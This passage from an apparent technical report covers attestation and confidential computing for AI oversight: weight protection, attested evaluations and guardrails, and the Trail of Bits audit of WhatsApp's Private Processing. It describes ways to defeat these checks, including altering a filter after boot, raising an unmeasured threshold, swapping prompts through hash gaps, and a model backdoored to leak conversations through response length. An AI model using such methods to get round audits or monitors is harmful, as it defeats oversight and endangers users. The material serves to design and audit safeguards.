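At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit on all connections, for instance with low-bandwidth cables, and suggests a yearly total of about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is roughly 1.6 kilobytes, or about 260 words, of output per second. This would be plenty for one researcher but very little for a public service with thousands of users. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate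 use.

A bandwidth limit is especially valuable alongside key release because it doesn't depend on the approved program being free of flaws. If an attacker takes over the loader after the key service has released the key, the service can't take the key back, but the limit still slows the copying of the weights and gives the developer time to notice.

### What laboratories have deployed

The components for key release are already in production. Some cloud key services have built-in policies for releasing keys to attested TEEs, and the necessary GPUs are on sale. Cohere offers a hosted service, Model Vault Encrypted, that runs inference in a confidential virtual machine and uses Intel's attestation service as the verifier. The check Cohere describes is for customers deciding whether it is safe to send data, not for deciding whether a server may have the weights. The private AI services that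 Apple, Google and WhatsApp run are also mainly meant to protect users' data.

Much of the published material on protecting weights consists of designs, such as those from NVIDIA and from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* proposes packaging the model as an encrypted container image (a standard software package) that stays unreadable until it reaches an attested TEE. NVIDIA and Red Hat both sell products for this market.

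Anthropic went somewhat further, saying in June 2025 that it was building its own system. It said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict what features would result. The system as described would protect less than the reference design. Methods for sharing encrypted memory between a processor and an AI chip were not yet well established, so Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. A key server would still withhold keys from an altered loader, but a malicious hypervisor might be able to read the weights after the approved loader had decrypted them.

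Anthropic mentioned "an additional layer" of outbound bandwidth limits as a possible later safeguard, which suggests it already used such limits elsewhere. Another possibility was for the loader to run the model only after a safety classifier had approved the request.

A year later, *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving language models confidentially, still described Anthropic's publication as a "high-level design". *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an outsider's forecast, gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. OpenAI includes encrypted weights in its list of security measures, but the list states intentions and is not evidence of deployment. The public evidence therefore supports describing key release for frontier weights as a design under development, though a laboratory could be running a pilot, or even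 a production system, without announcing it.

Laboratories have reasons to keep details of their security private, so outsiders can only estimate which of RAND's security levels they meet. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, makes this point and adds that some weights are still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expects developers to reduce this practice until weights stay inside data centres. Until then, a thief can try to steal weights from a laptop without needing a key service to release the keys.

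## Attested evaluations and attested safeguards

An auditor wants to know how a model behaves, whereas a key server only has to recognize an approved program before it releases the weights. Attestation can support two separate claims about the model's behavior. An attested evaluation proves that a specific test, run on specific weights, gave a specific result, while an attested safeguard proves that a specific filter processed a specific response.

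In the hospital example, an attested evaluation would let a regulator who wasn't present confirm that the auditor's score came from that version of the model and that set of questions. The regulator would learn nothing from it about today's patient summaries, including whether the weapons filter had checked them. An attested safeguard would accompany a single summary and show that the filter had checked it, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had tested the model or how well it scored.

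### A secret test on a secret model

Developers rarely give outsiders their model weights. Auditors, in turn, want to keep their test questions secret, because a model that has trained on them will score well without being any safer. If an auditor sends the questions through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of roughly half of 31 models. It adds that developers can accidentally break contracts and promises not to keep logs.

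Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol in which neither side has to reveal anything to the other. The model provider supplies the weights. The auditor supplies the test code and the test data, which it has agreed with a regulator. A cloud company that nobody needs to trust with the data runs the machine. An audit goes like this:

1. A TEE starts from a published software image that anyone can rebuild. As in key release, it puts a one-time public key in its attestation report.
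2. The provider checks the report, encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can decrypt them, and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test code and data.
3. The TEE decrypts and hashes what it received. It runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither side's code can alter the recorded hashes.
4. The test code outputs one aggregate result, such as a percentage.
5. The TEE publishes a signed statement in a public log and shuts down.

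The statement binds together five things:

signature over (image measurement, H(weights), H(test code), H(test data), result)

The hashes commit the provider to the weights and the auditor to the questions without disclosing either. If the auditor later shows a regulator the questions, the regulator can hash them and confirm that they were used for the published score. The provider never reads the auditor's code, so it relies on the sandbox and the narrow output to prevent that code from leaking the weights, since a single percentage can carry very little information about them.

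The protocol also has a stage for users, in which a second TEE fetches the audit statement from the log and loads a model only if its hash matches the audited model's. Each response comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the model's audit score. A user who receives a harmful response could give that statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

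The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, so everyone had to trust Amazon, which runs the cloud and vouches for the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware so that people can choose which result to believe. They acknowledge that each repetition puts the weights and the questions on another platform, and that one broken platform is enough to leak them.

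### What the prototype cost

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Because memory was limited, they had to quantize it, reducing each weight to 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (which tests knowledge), a summarization task, and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers). They repeated the runs without a TEE and on a GPU with 16-bit weights.

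| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No TEE, 8 cores, 4-bit weights | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No TEE, L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The TEE itself slowed the model by only about 10% on the same number of cores. The cost more than doubled because the team had to rent a machine twice as large, half of which the TEE did not use. Most of the remaining gap comes from running a language model without a GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) take about 15 hours in the TEE and just over 8 minutes on the GPU.

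The paper says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but its own figures show that this ratio is for an ordinary processor and that the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. That would be acceptable for a short list of handcrafted questions but impractical for a large test suite. The team expected a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost as little as five times ordinary inference. NVIDIA later reported throughput losses of a few percent, which suggests the cost could be even lower.

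### From stand-ins to a proprietary model

An earlier pilot had already used a GPU, with much less at stake. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to run an evaluation across their organizations. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes the setup, a confidential container on Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the exchange. Each side published a mock version of its asset, a researcher wrote the evaluation against the mocks, and both sides reviewed and signed the code before it ran on the real assets.

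The "real" assets were substitutes too. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's secret questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Some asked for a simple indicator, like a browser's padlock icon, in place of the technical detail.

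The pilot therefore tested whether two organizations could jointly approve a computation. It did not involve anything valuable to protect, an evaluation of realistic size, or a cluster of GPUs, where the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model. The outside researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which the developer of a proprietary model would probably not allow.

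In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of a proprietary Gemini model on secret questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). *Double Blind Evals* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluation institute AVERI used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

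*Double Blind Evals* also addresses the problem of exposed architecture. Either side may redact parts of its code if software in the TEE confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list can include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, for example, but not one that opens a network connection. The rule has to be stricter for the evaluator's code, because the evaluator receives the results and its code could hide fragments of the model in them.

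Trask, Messing and colleagues' security argument assumes that the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer do not collude. In these pilots Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the party from which the evaluators were hiding their questions had physical access to the machine. NVIDIA does not claim that its design resists physical attacks. The paper also says that outsiders can rebuild every layer above the chip's firmware from public source code. Google's cloud did not meet that standard for virtual machine firmware in Sardar's July 2025 comparison, so an evaluator should check this before uploading any questions. None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions. An evaluator could remove much of the doubt by choosing a cloud company that does not own the model.

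The US standards agency NIST has agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' models and other organizations' data. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### Looking inside the model

All of these tests rely only on the model's answers to prompts. Auditors sometimes want more, such as the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer, which may reveal problems that don't show in the answers. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report a trial of this by Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, using a tool from the UK institute that copies activations as each layer runs. Both writers work for Tinfoil, which sold the confidential computing platform used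 in the trial.

Turning on confidential computing slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4% with the inspection tool attached, compared with 6.7% without it. Normally, the serving software records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and then has the GPU replay them in one go. The tool cannot copy anything out during a replay, so the CPU has to send each instruction separately, and encryption delays each exchange between the CPU and GPU.

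Those percentages compare the same tool with confidential computing on and off. In the post's one full set of timings, inspection with confidential computing took almost five times as long as ordinary serving without inspection or confidential computing. Most of that slowdown comes from abandoning the replay, which McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could keep for the layers nobody is inspecting. Even the current slowdown is bearable for an occasional audit. The trial is better evidence of speed than of secrecy, because the H200 it used belongs to the same generation as the H100, which does not encrypt traffic between GPUs.

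### Proving that a filter ran

Unlike a one-time evaluation, a safeguard has to work on every response. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case of an AI agent developer who advertises a safety filter and then skips it. AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and to act through tools such as web search. Users of someone else's agent can't see whether any filter runs, and the developer won't publish the agent because its instructions are proprietary.

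The solution is an open-source wrapper program that contains the filter and controls everything entering or leaving the agent. The wrapper starts inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. Only then does the developer load the private agent, which the hardware doesn't measure. For each prompt x, the wrapper produces a filtered response r and requests a signed report containing

d = H(x, r)

The user computes the expected measurement from the public source code, hashes the prompt and response, and compares the results with the report. A match means that this wrapper, with this filter, produced this response to this prompt.

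The researchers built the system on AWS Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They then simulated cheating, and the check detected it in all 10 trials with altered filter code and all 200 trials with an altered report or response.

| Step | In the TEE | Outside a TEE | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (filter for unsafe content) | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's response, same prompts | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
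| Loki (filter that checks facts by web search) | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's response, same prompts | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues give the average overhead as 34%, though the four measurements average 30%. Individual timings varied so widely that the difference hardly matters. Signing the report takes another tenth of a second, and checking it takes 5 milliseconds. The machine costs $0.19 an hour, or roughly $140 a month. That is 18.5 times the price of the smallest machine that could run the agent normally, which costs about $0.01 an hour. Neither the delay nor the price is much of an obstacle for a chatbot with paying users.

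The proof covers less than the table might suggest. In the experiments, the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard 3 both ran outside the TEE, and the wrapper called them through other companies' interfaces. The report therefore proves that the wrapper sent the text to a service offering Llama Guard and acted on the reply. The researchers say the verifier must decide whether to trust outside services, which includes deciding whether this one really ran Llama Guard. To close this gap, an auditor would have to require the filter model itself to run inside a TEE with a GPU.

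The researchers warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. Because the filter has to be public, a malicious developer can practise against a copy until the agent's misleading answers pass. The private agent might also exploit a bug in the wrapper to bypass the filter from within. To reduce that risk, the researchers propose letting developers load only text instructions, with no executable code. They also want the field to agree on which open filters count as good practice, since few users could judge a filter from its source code.

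In the researchers' demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users receive a report when they ask for one. A response without a report could have come from anywhere, so the hospital's software would need to request a report every time and reject any summary that lacks one.

### Attesting training and data

Besides a test score or a filter, an outsider might want to verify other things about a model, such as what data it was trained on and which model it was derived from. In *Laminator* (2024), Duddu and colleagues proposed a general method called property attestation for machine learning. A TEE runs an operation such as training or testing, hashes all its inputs and outputs, and signs the hashes together. The signed results fill in a "property card", a checkable version of the fact sheets that developers publish about their models.

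Their prototype ran all the computation inside one Intel SGX enclave. This worked for classifiers, but SGX's limits on memory and GPUs made it impractical for large language models.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended the method to large models, using an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine and an H100. Their main difficulty was the data. Training software leaves a large dataset on disk, where the operator can tamper with it at any moment, and reads records in random order. Hashing the file once at the start would miss later changes, and an ordinary running hash would give a different value for each order. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which depends on which records the program read but not on their order. A simple version hashes each record and adds up the results:

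M = h(d1) + h(d2) + ... + h(dn) mod N

The program hashes each record when reading it, so the sum reflects the data the model actually learned from. The system covers dataset preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantization, testing and chat sessions. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations and used an automated prover to check the protocol's logic. Their threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks but includes an adversary who controls the host machine, which matters when the developer being checked also owns the server.

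### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

To learn whether the hospital is using the version that passed, the auditor compares two hashes:

H(weights tested) = H(weights serving the hospital)

The left side comes from the attested evaluation. The right side usually can't come from the boot measurements, because the server loads the weights after it boots. Instead, the measured serving program has to either hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in its report, or contain the approved hash and refuse to load weights that don't match it.

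Even a trivial change to the weights fails this comparison, while some changes that matter a great deal leave the weights alone.

| Change after the evaluation | Does the weight hash still match? | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization before deployment | No | An attested conversion, or a new test of the quantized model |
| Fine-tuning of the weights | No | Attested training from the tested model, and a new test |
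| Fine-tuning through a separate adapter | Yes, if the hash covers only the original weights | A hash of the adapter as well |
| A new system prompt | Yes | A hash of the prompt as well |
| Removal of the filter | Yes | A measurement of the program containing the filter |

Quantization is the most ordinary of these, since it makes a model cheaper to run. In Schnabl and colleagues' approach, a TEE first converts the model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. They argue that a test of the quantized version can then stand for the full one. The signed statement proves where the quantized model came from, but their own results give reason to doubt that the score carries over. The 4-bit version scored 51.4% on MMLU in the TEE, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9% on a GPU, though a difference in context size (how much text the model can take in) may account for part of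 the gap. It would be safer to test whichever version the hospital will use.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, makes the same issue more serious because its purpose is to change behaviour. PAL\*M can prove that a new model was produced by training a tested one on a particular dataset, but the old score still applies only to the tested model. Changes made with adapters are easier to miss. These small add-on modules alter a model's behaviour without changing its original weights, so an auditor who checks only the main file would find that it matches the tested model exactly.

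A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Proof-of-Guardrail instead leaves the agent's instructions private and unmeasured, so the developer can rewrite them at any time without affecting the proof. Microsoft's approach is better for the hospital because the auditor could test the model with the approved prompt and ask for a new evaluation whenever the prompt's hash changes.

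### Where attestation fits among levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to accept on the developer's word.

| Arrangement | Who can see the questions | Who can see the weights | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through the developer's interface | Auditor and developer | Developer | Which model answered, and that the developer didn't keep the questions |
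| Auditor receives the weights | Auditor | Auditor and developer | That the developer deploys the same weights |
| Attested evaluation | Auditor | Developer | That the developer deploys the same weights |
| Attested evaluation with attested serving | Auditor | Developer | That users' requests go to the attested machines |

The last two rows also require trusting the hardware. As far as Trask, Messing and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark, so most auditors are in the first row. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a recap from the safety organization FAR.AI, reports that outside evaluators often see little of how companies develop their models. It suggests that better tools could make developers willing to grant more access.

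*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) grades whole audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that can withstand deception. Attestation is most useful towards the top of that scale, where auditors must rule out deception and need evidence that the company cannot fake. Auditors who trust the company can rely on documents and interviews. A single attested evaluation covers only one moment, so reaching the top level would take fresh reports from the serving machines for as long as the model is in use. It would also take access to staff and internal records, because attestation cannot show how a company decides what to test or what it does with a bad result.

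## What a valid attestation report does and does not prove

A valid attestation report doesn't show that a system is safe. To conclude from the report that it is, an auditor has to accept seven claims, each of which depends on the ones before it.

| Claim | What has to support it |
|---|---|
| The signature on the report is valid | Cryptography |
| The signing key belongs to a genuine chip | The vendor's certificate, and the chip's protection of its key |
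| The machine loaded the software that the report measures | The chip's measurements |
| The same software is still running | The security of the operating system and the application |
| The software comes from the source code that reviewers read | A reproducible build, or a builder the auditor trusts |
| The source code enforces the stated policy | Code review and testing |
| The model then behaves acceptably | Evaluations, and reasons to think they carry over to real use |

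Hardware can support at most the first three claims. If the auditor were 95% sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones held, she would be only about 70% sure of all seven, since 0.95<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.70. In practice her confidence would vary from claim to claim, because forging a signature without the key is close to impossible, but few people would be 95% sure of a claim about a language model's behaviour.

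### What auditors found in WhatsApp

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses a language model to summarize users' messages inside confidential virtual machines, so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, cannot read them. Before launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the system. Six consultants worked on it in February 2025 with full access to the source code. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describe 28 issues, eight of them of high severity:

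| What was missing | Possible consequence | Status after Meta's fixes |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh value from the user's app in each report | An attacker who broke in once could reuse the report indefinitely | Resolved |
| A check of the firmware version against AMD's certificate | Compromised old firmware could pass as patched | Resolved |
| A link between reports and Meta's own machines | The app could trust a key stolen from an AMD chip elsewhere | Partly resolved |
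| A check of the GPU's attestation report | A device posing as a GPU could copy users' data | Resolved |
| Protection against hostile environment variables | An insider could run their own code beside users' messages | Resolved |
| Measurement of the tables describing the hardware | A malicious hypervisor could read protected memory | Resolved |
| A way for outsiders to rebuild the software | Reviewers could miss hidden code | Partly resolved |
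| A check of which public log listed the software | The app could accept software from an unmonitored test log | Resolved |

The first four problems are failures to check what the hardware evidence is supposed to establish. For example, the app accepted the firmware version stated in the report without checking it. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) attributes the problems to implementation and deployment, not to the basic design of TEEs. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

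### Settings outside the measurement

The problems with environment variables and hardware tables are harder to notice because the report would have passed every check. A measurement covers only what the machine hashes. Gloria Z uses the term "measurement completeness" for the requirement that a measurement cover everything that affects how the model operates, and considers gaps in coverage perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail.

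WhatsApp's virtual machines read configuration files from a disk that the host supplied, and no measurement covered that disk. One file set environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts, and some of these can make the program load additional code. Someone at Meta with access to the host could therefore have run their own code inside the virtual machine and read users' messages, while the attestation report still showed the approved software.

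The hardware tables had a similar gap. A hypervisor gives each virtual machine these tables to describe its attached devices, so a malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with access to memory that should have been protected.

Meta still does not measure the configuration file, but the virtual machine now accepts only a fixed set of variables from it, with short values made up of harmless characters. For the tables, Meta added their expected hash to the measurement, and a new boot program checks that the tables match it. Trail of Bits recommends either measuring each input or treating it as potentially hostile.

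Measuring a setting is safer than validating it, because validation works only if the developer has anticipated every dangerous value. But if the hash covers every setting, even a new server name produces a new measurement that someone has to approve. A sensible division would be to measure any setting that affects privacy or safety and validate the rest.

In the hospital example, the weapons filter might give each response a risk score and block anything above a threshold. If the program reads that threshold from an unmeasured file, the developer can set it so high that the filter blocks nothing, and the auditor would still receive the same measurements.

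### Changes after boot

Suppose the hospital's server starts the approved software on Monday. On Wednesday, an attacker exploits a flaw in the kernel, which controls everything else in the virtual machine, and alters the filter in memory so that it approves every response. On Thursday, the auditor sends a fresh nonce. The attacker didn't record the change, so the register still holds Monday's value, and the chip signs that value. The nonce proves only that the signature is new, and the measurements still describe the software as it was when it started on Monday.

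When the computer industry was first developing security chips for PCs, Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that attestation assumes nobody can overwrite the software after the machine has measured it. They thought this was hard to guarantee because attackers could easily manipulate the operating systems of the time.

Adding measurements later doesn't necessarily help. Meta considered packaging applications separately inside the virtual machine, with an agent that would add each package's measurement to the report. Hess and colleagues warned that an application could break out of its package and make the agent report false measurements.

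The usual defence is a minimal image, which contains only the kernel, a startup program and the application. It leaves out remote login, command shells and package managers, which could help an attacker change a running system. Gloria Z would ideally remove the kernel too, but the GPU driver needs one. Tinfoil, a confidential computing company, adds a small boot program that enforces a measured configuration file and collects the GPU's report before the model starts. This covers more of the startup process, but it wouldn't detect a kernel that an attacker compromised two days later. Regular restarts would clear changes held only in memory, although the attacker could exploit the same flaw again.

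### From the running program to its source code

The chip measures a binary, the machine code that a computer runs, but reviewers mostly read source code. When Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system, outsiders had no way to match the binaries to their source code. The images combined public Linux packages with programs that Meta had compiled itself. Someone had also compiled the boot firmware by hand and put it in internal storage. Hess and colleagues note that changing a single machine instruction could create a backdoor. They believed that one engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff were very unlikely to find.

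A reproducible build solves this problem. The auditor compiles the source code she reviewed and compares her result with the measurement in the report. If they match, either nobody tampered with the original build or the same tampering affected both builds, for instance through a shared compiler.

Few projects achieve full reproducibility, because build output tends to include details of the machine that produced it. A common alternative is a trusted builder, an automated service that compiles the code and signs a statement identifying the source code it used. This is much easier to set up, but the auditor has to trust whoever runs the builder.

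Meta now builds the images automatically and records the version of every open-source component. It has also based one image on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. These steps make it harder for a single engineer to add something to an image unnoticed. However, as of the final audit report in August 2025, outsiders still could not fully rebuild the images.

AI developers face a further difficulty because their serving software may contain trade secrets. A developer could let an auditor inspect and build the code privately, but the hospital would then have to trust the auditor's findings. Gloria Z leaves open whether anyone can judge such software properly from a partial view.

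### What transparency logs add

A transparency log is a public list that its keeper is supposed to extend but never rewrite. The developer adds the measurement of each release, and the user's app won't connect to software that isn't listed. This makes it hard to send one person to a specially modified server without leaving public evidence. According to a second audit, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the internet company Cloudflare keeps WhatsApp's logs, which cover virtual machine images and hashes of the model's prompts.

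A log doesn't stop a developer from releasing bad software. Hess and colleagues judged WhatsApp by a standard of "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. The risk of discovery may be enough to deter a company from reading its users' messages. It is much less reassuring for a filter that blocks help with weapons, because a few days without the filter could allow serious harm.

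Reviewers also need the files themselves to discover problems, because the log contains only hashes. Meta planned to publish its virtual machine images, but only contracted reviewers under a confidentiality agreement can examine the model weights and prompts. Trail of Bits asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it.

Entries originally never expired, so an insider could also have brought back an old image with a known flaw. Virtual machine images now expire after three weeks.

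One weakness was still unresolved in the final report. Cloudflare signs each update to the log separately, so if it colluded with Meta it could show different histories to different people. Hess and colleagues suggest linking the updates:

D(n+1) = H(D(n), T(n+1))

Here D(n) is the log's digest after update n, and T(n+1) is the next entry. The boot register works in much the same way. Two people with the same latest digest would know they had seen the same history. Meta replied that cheating would already require two separate companies to cooperate, and that it planned to add cryptographic verification later. Trail of Bits treated such collusion as outside its review.

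### When the approved code doesn't enforce the policy

WhatsApp's virtual machines contained a check that the model weights and prompts appeared in the log. During testing, the auditors changed a file so it no longer matched the log. The check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway. The mistake was in the instructions for starting the two programs, so someone who read only the checking program would have missed it. Those instructions were part of the approved image, so the attestation report would still have been valid.

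Meta fixed the fault. Trail of Bits says many of the problems it found would have shown up in negative testing, which means deliberately giving the system bad inputs to see whether it rejects them. An auditor should therefore ask for test results as well as source code.

A safeguard can also run exactly as written and still fail to do its job. Proof-of-Guardrail's filter missed almost half of the unsafe content in its test, and each unsafe response it missed could have carried a valid proof that the filter ran.

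### What a hash reveals about a model

A hash identifies a set of weights but contains no information about how the model behaves, so the hash of a model trained to cause harm looks as random as any other. A matching hash is useful only because it lets the auditor apply what she already knows about those exact weights, such as their test results.

Hess and colleagues describe how an insider could hide an attack in the weights by training a model to write unusually long responses whenever a message contains certain keywords. The responses would still be encrypted, but anyone watching the network could use their length to pick out those conversations. All the software would be running as approved. Meta agreed that the attack was possible but considered its impact low, and the issue was still unresolved in the final report.

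Even the identification can fail if the hash leaves something out. WhatsApp's system hashes the contents of each file, then hashes those results together in alphabetical order of file name. It doesn't include the names themselves. Suppose the approved set has separate prompts, A and B, for long and short conversations:

| | Approved files | Rearranged files |
|---|---|---|
| First file | Long conversations: prompt A | Ignored file: prompt A |
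| Second file | Short conversations: prompt B | Long conversations: prompt B |
| Combined hash | H(H(A) \|\| H(B)) | H(H(A) \|\| H(B)) |

The hashes match, but the system now uses prompt B for long conversations. The same rearrangement could swap one set of weights for another. Meta left this unresolved, arguing that these files cannot run code and that its internal controls make the attack difficult. That argument is reasonable if the only concern is message theft. A safety auditor has more reason to object, because using the wrong prompt or weights could itself cause harm.

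Gloria Z warns of similar mistakes in schemes designed to hide a model's architecture or allow quantization. If such a scheme doesn't fix the order of the weights, or hashes them too early during loading, two models that behave very differently could share a hash.

### A true test result may not predict behaviour

An attested evaluation gives the auditor a genuine score for a known model, but she still has to interpret it. Suppose the model and filter produce no harmful answers to 500 test prompts about weapons. If real requests were random draws from the same source as the test prompts, she could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.6%, because (1 − 0.006)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.05. A failure rate of 0.6% would still mean about 600 harmful answers in 100,000 such requests.

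Real requests will probably differ from the auditor's test prompts. People trying to get around the filter will look for wording she didn't think of, and the hospital's patient notes may be much longer than her prompts or written in another language. A misconfigured test environment can also produce a valid attestation report.

Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a test of one component as a test of the whole system and the organization running it. They also say that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it, or as users change their behaviour. Attestation can reveal changes to the model and software if the measurements cover them, but not changes in how people use the same model.

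### Attesting properties instead of programs

Researchers have long looked for a form of attestation that describes what a program does. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) argued that outsiders want to know whether a program obeys a security policy, but attestation identifies only the binary that is running. Checking exact binaries also becomes impractical as software changes. If users can install any combination of 20 optional patches, there are 2<sup>20</sup> (more than a million) combinations to approve.

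In an alternative called semantic remote attestation, the program runs inside a trusted language runtime such as the Java Virtual Machine. The runtime executes the program's instructions, so it can analyse them beforehand and observe what they do. The outside party sends its own checking code, and the runtime reports the results.

Haldar and colleagues built two prototypes. The first, for a file-sharing network, used code to check that each machine gave its own address and had the files it offered. This blocked two kinds of false message that attackers could use to flood a victim with traffic. Sending 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without the checks. The second, for a volunteer project searching for large prime numbers, tested each computer's speed and arithmetic accuracy so that the project could assign suitable work.

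These checks were simple and had precise definitions of success. The researchers had no trusted hardware, so the prototypes did not test that part of the design. The runtime and its standard libraries would still need ordinary attestation by hash. The method can add evidence about programs running inside the runtime, but the auditor still has to trust the runtime itself.

Sadeghi and Stüble proposed property-based attestation, in which a trusted third party examines a configuration and certifies that it has a property, such as keeping programs strictly separate. The machine can then prove that it has the property without revealing its exact software. The developer can install an update without disrupting everyone who relies on the property, provided the certifier confirms that the property still holds. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) later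 described a protocol for this approach.

Someone still has to establish that the configuration has the property. Sadeghi and Stüble called this "difficult, if not impossible" in practice and left the evaluation method out of scope.

In AI systems, the idea works best for the ordinary software around the model. A reviewer could plausibly certify that a program sends every response through a filter, or that it opens no unexpected network connections. Proof-of-Guardrail's wrapper is fairly similar to the checking code in the file-sharing prototype. But no comparable analysis of a large language model's weights can establish that the model will never help someone build a weapon, so a certificate that it was "safe" would largely be a signed opinion about its test results.

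### Example: a report for "model M with filter F"

Suppose a company tells an auditor that it runs model M with filter F, and sends her an attestation report as proof. The report contains her nonce, the measurement of the serving software, and hashes that the software supplied for M and F. The signature, certificates and firmware version all pass her checks. What she can assert depends on what else she has examined.

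| Evidence | What she may assert | What she may not assert |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | If the chip and its key are secure, a genuine chip signed this report after she sent the nonce. It contains the measurements recorded at startup. | The machine loaded M and F. Without knowing the software, she can't rule out that it supplied false hashes. |
| The report, the reviewed source code, a matching rebuild, and known hashes for M and F | The machine started software that, according to her review, loads M and sends every response through F. | Nobody has altered the software since startup. Every hospital request reaches this machine. The company has no other machine running M without F. |
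| All of that, plus an attested evaluation of M with F | M with F achieved this score on these questions. | M is safe, or F will block every dangerous response. |

She could link the report to a particular hospital request if the hospital's software checked an attestation tied to its own connection. She still wouldn't learn about machines the company hadn't declared. Brundage and colleagues think their two highest levels of audit assurance, including the one that rules out significant deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

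With all the evidence in the table, she might write: "On 3 March, a machine with a genuine chip reported that it had started software I rebuilt from reviewed source code. That software loads M and applies F to every response. M and F produced no harmful answers to my 500 test prompts."

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Her findings should lapse if the company changes the weights, the filter or the serving software, or if researchers find a serious flaw in the chip's firmware. The findings also need an expiry date, because an attacker could alter the running software without changing anything in the attestation report.

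## When private processing limits oversight

An auditor who has confirmed that a company runs model M with filter F may still want to know how people use the model. If the company uses private inference, it may be unable to tell her, because private inference prevents the provider from reading users' prompts or the model's answers. In the hospital example, the isolation that keeps patient notes from the developer's staff would also stop them from noticing a hospital employee who asked the model how to poison someone.

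### Private inference services

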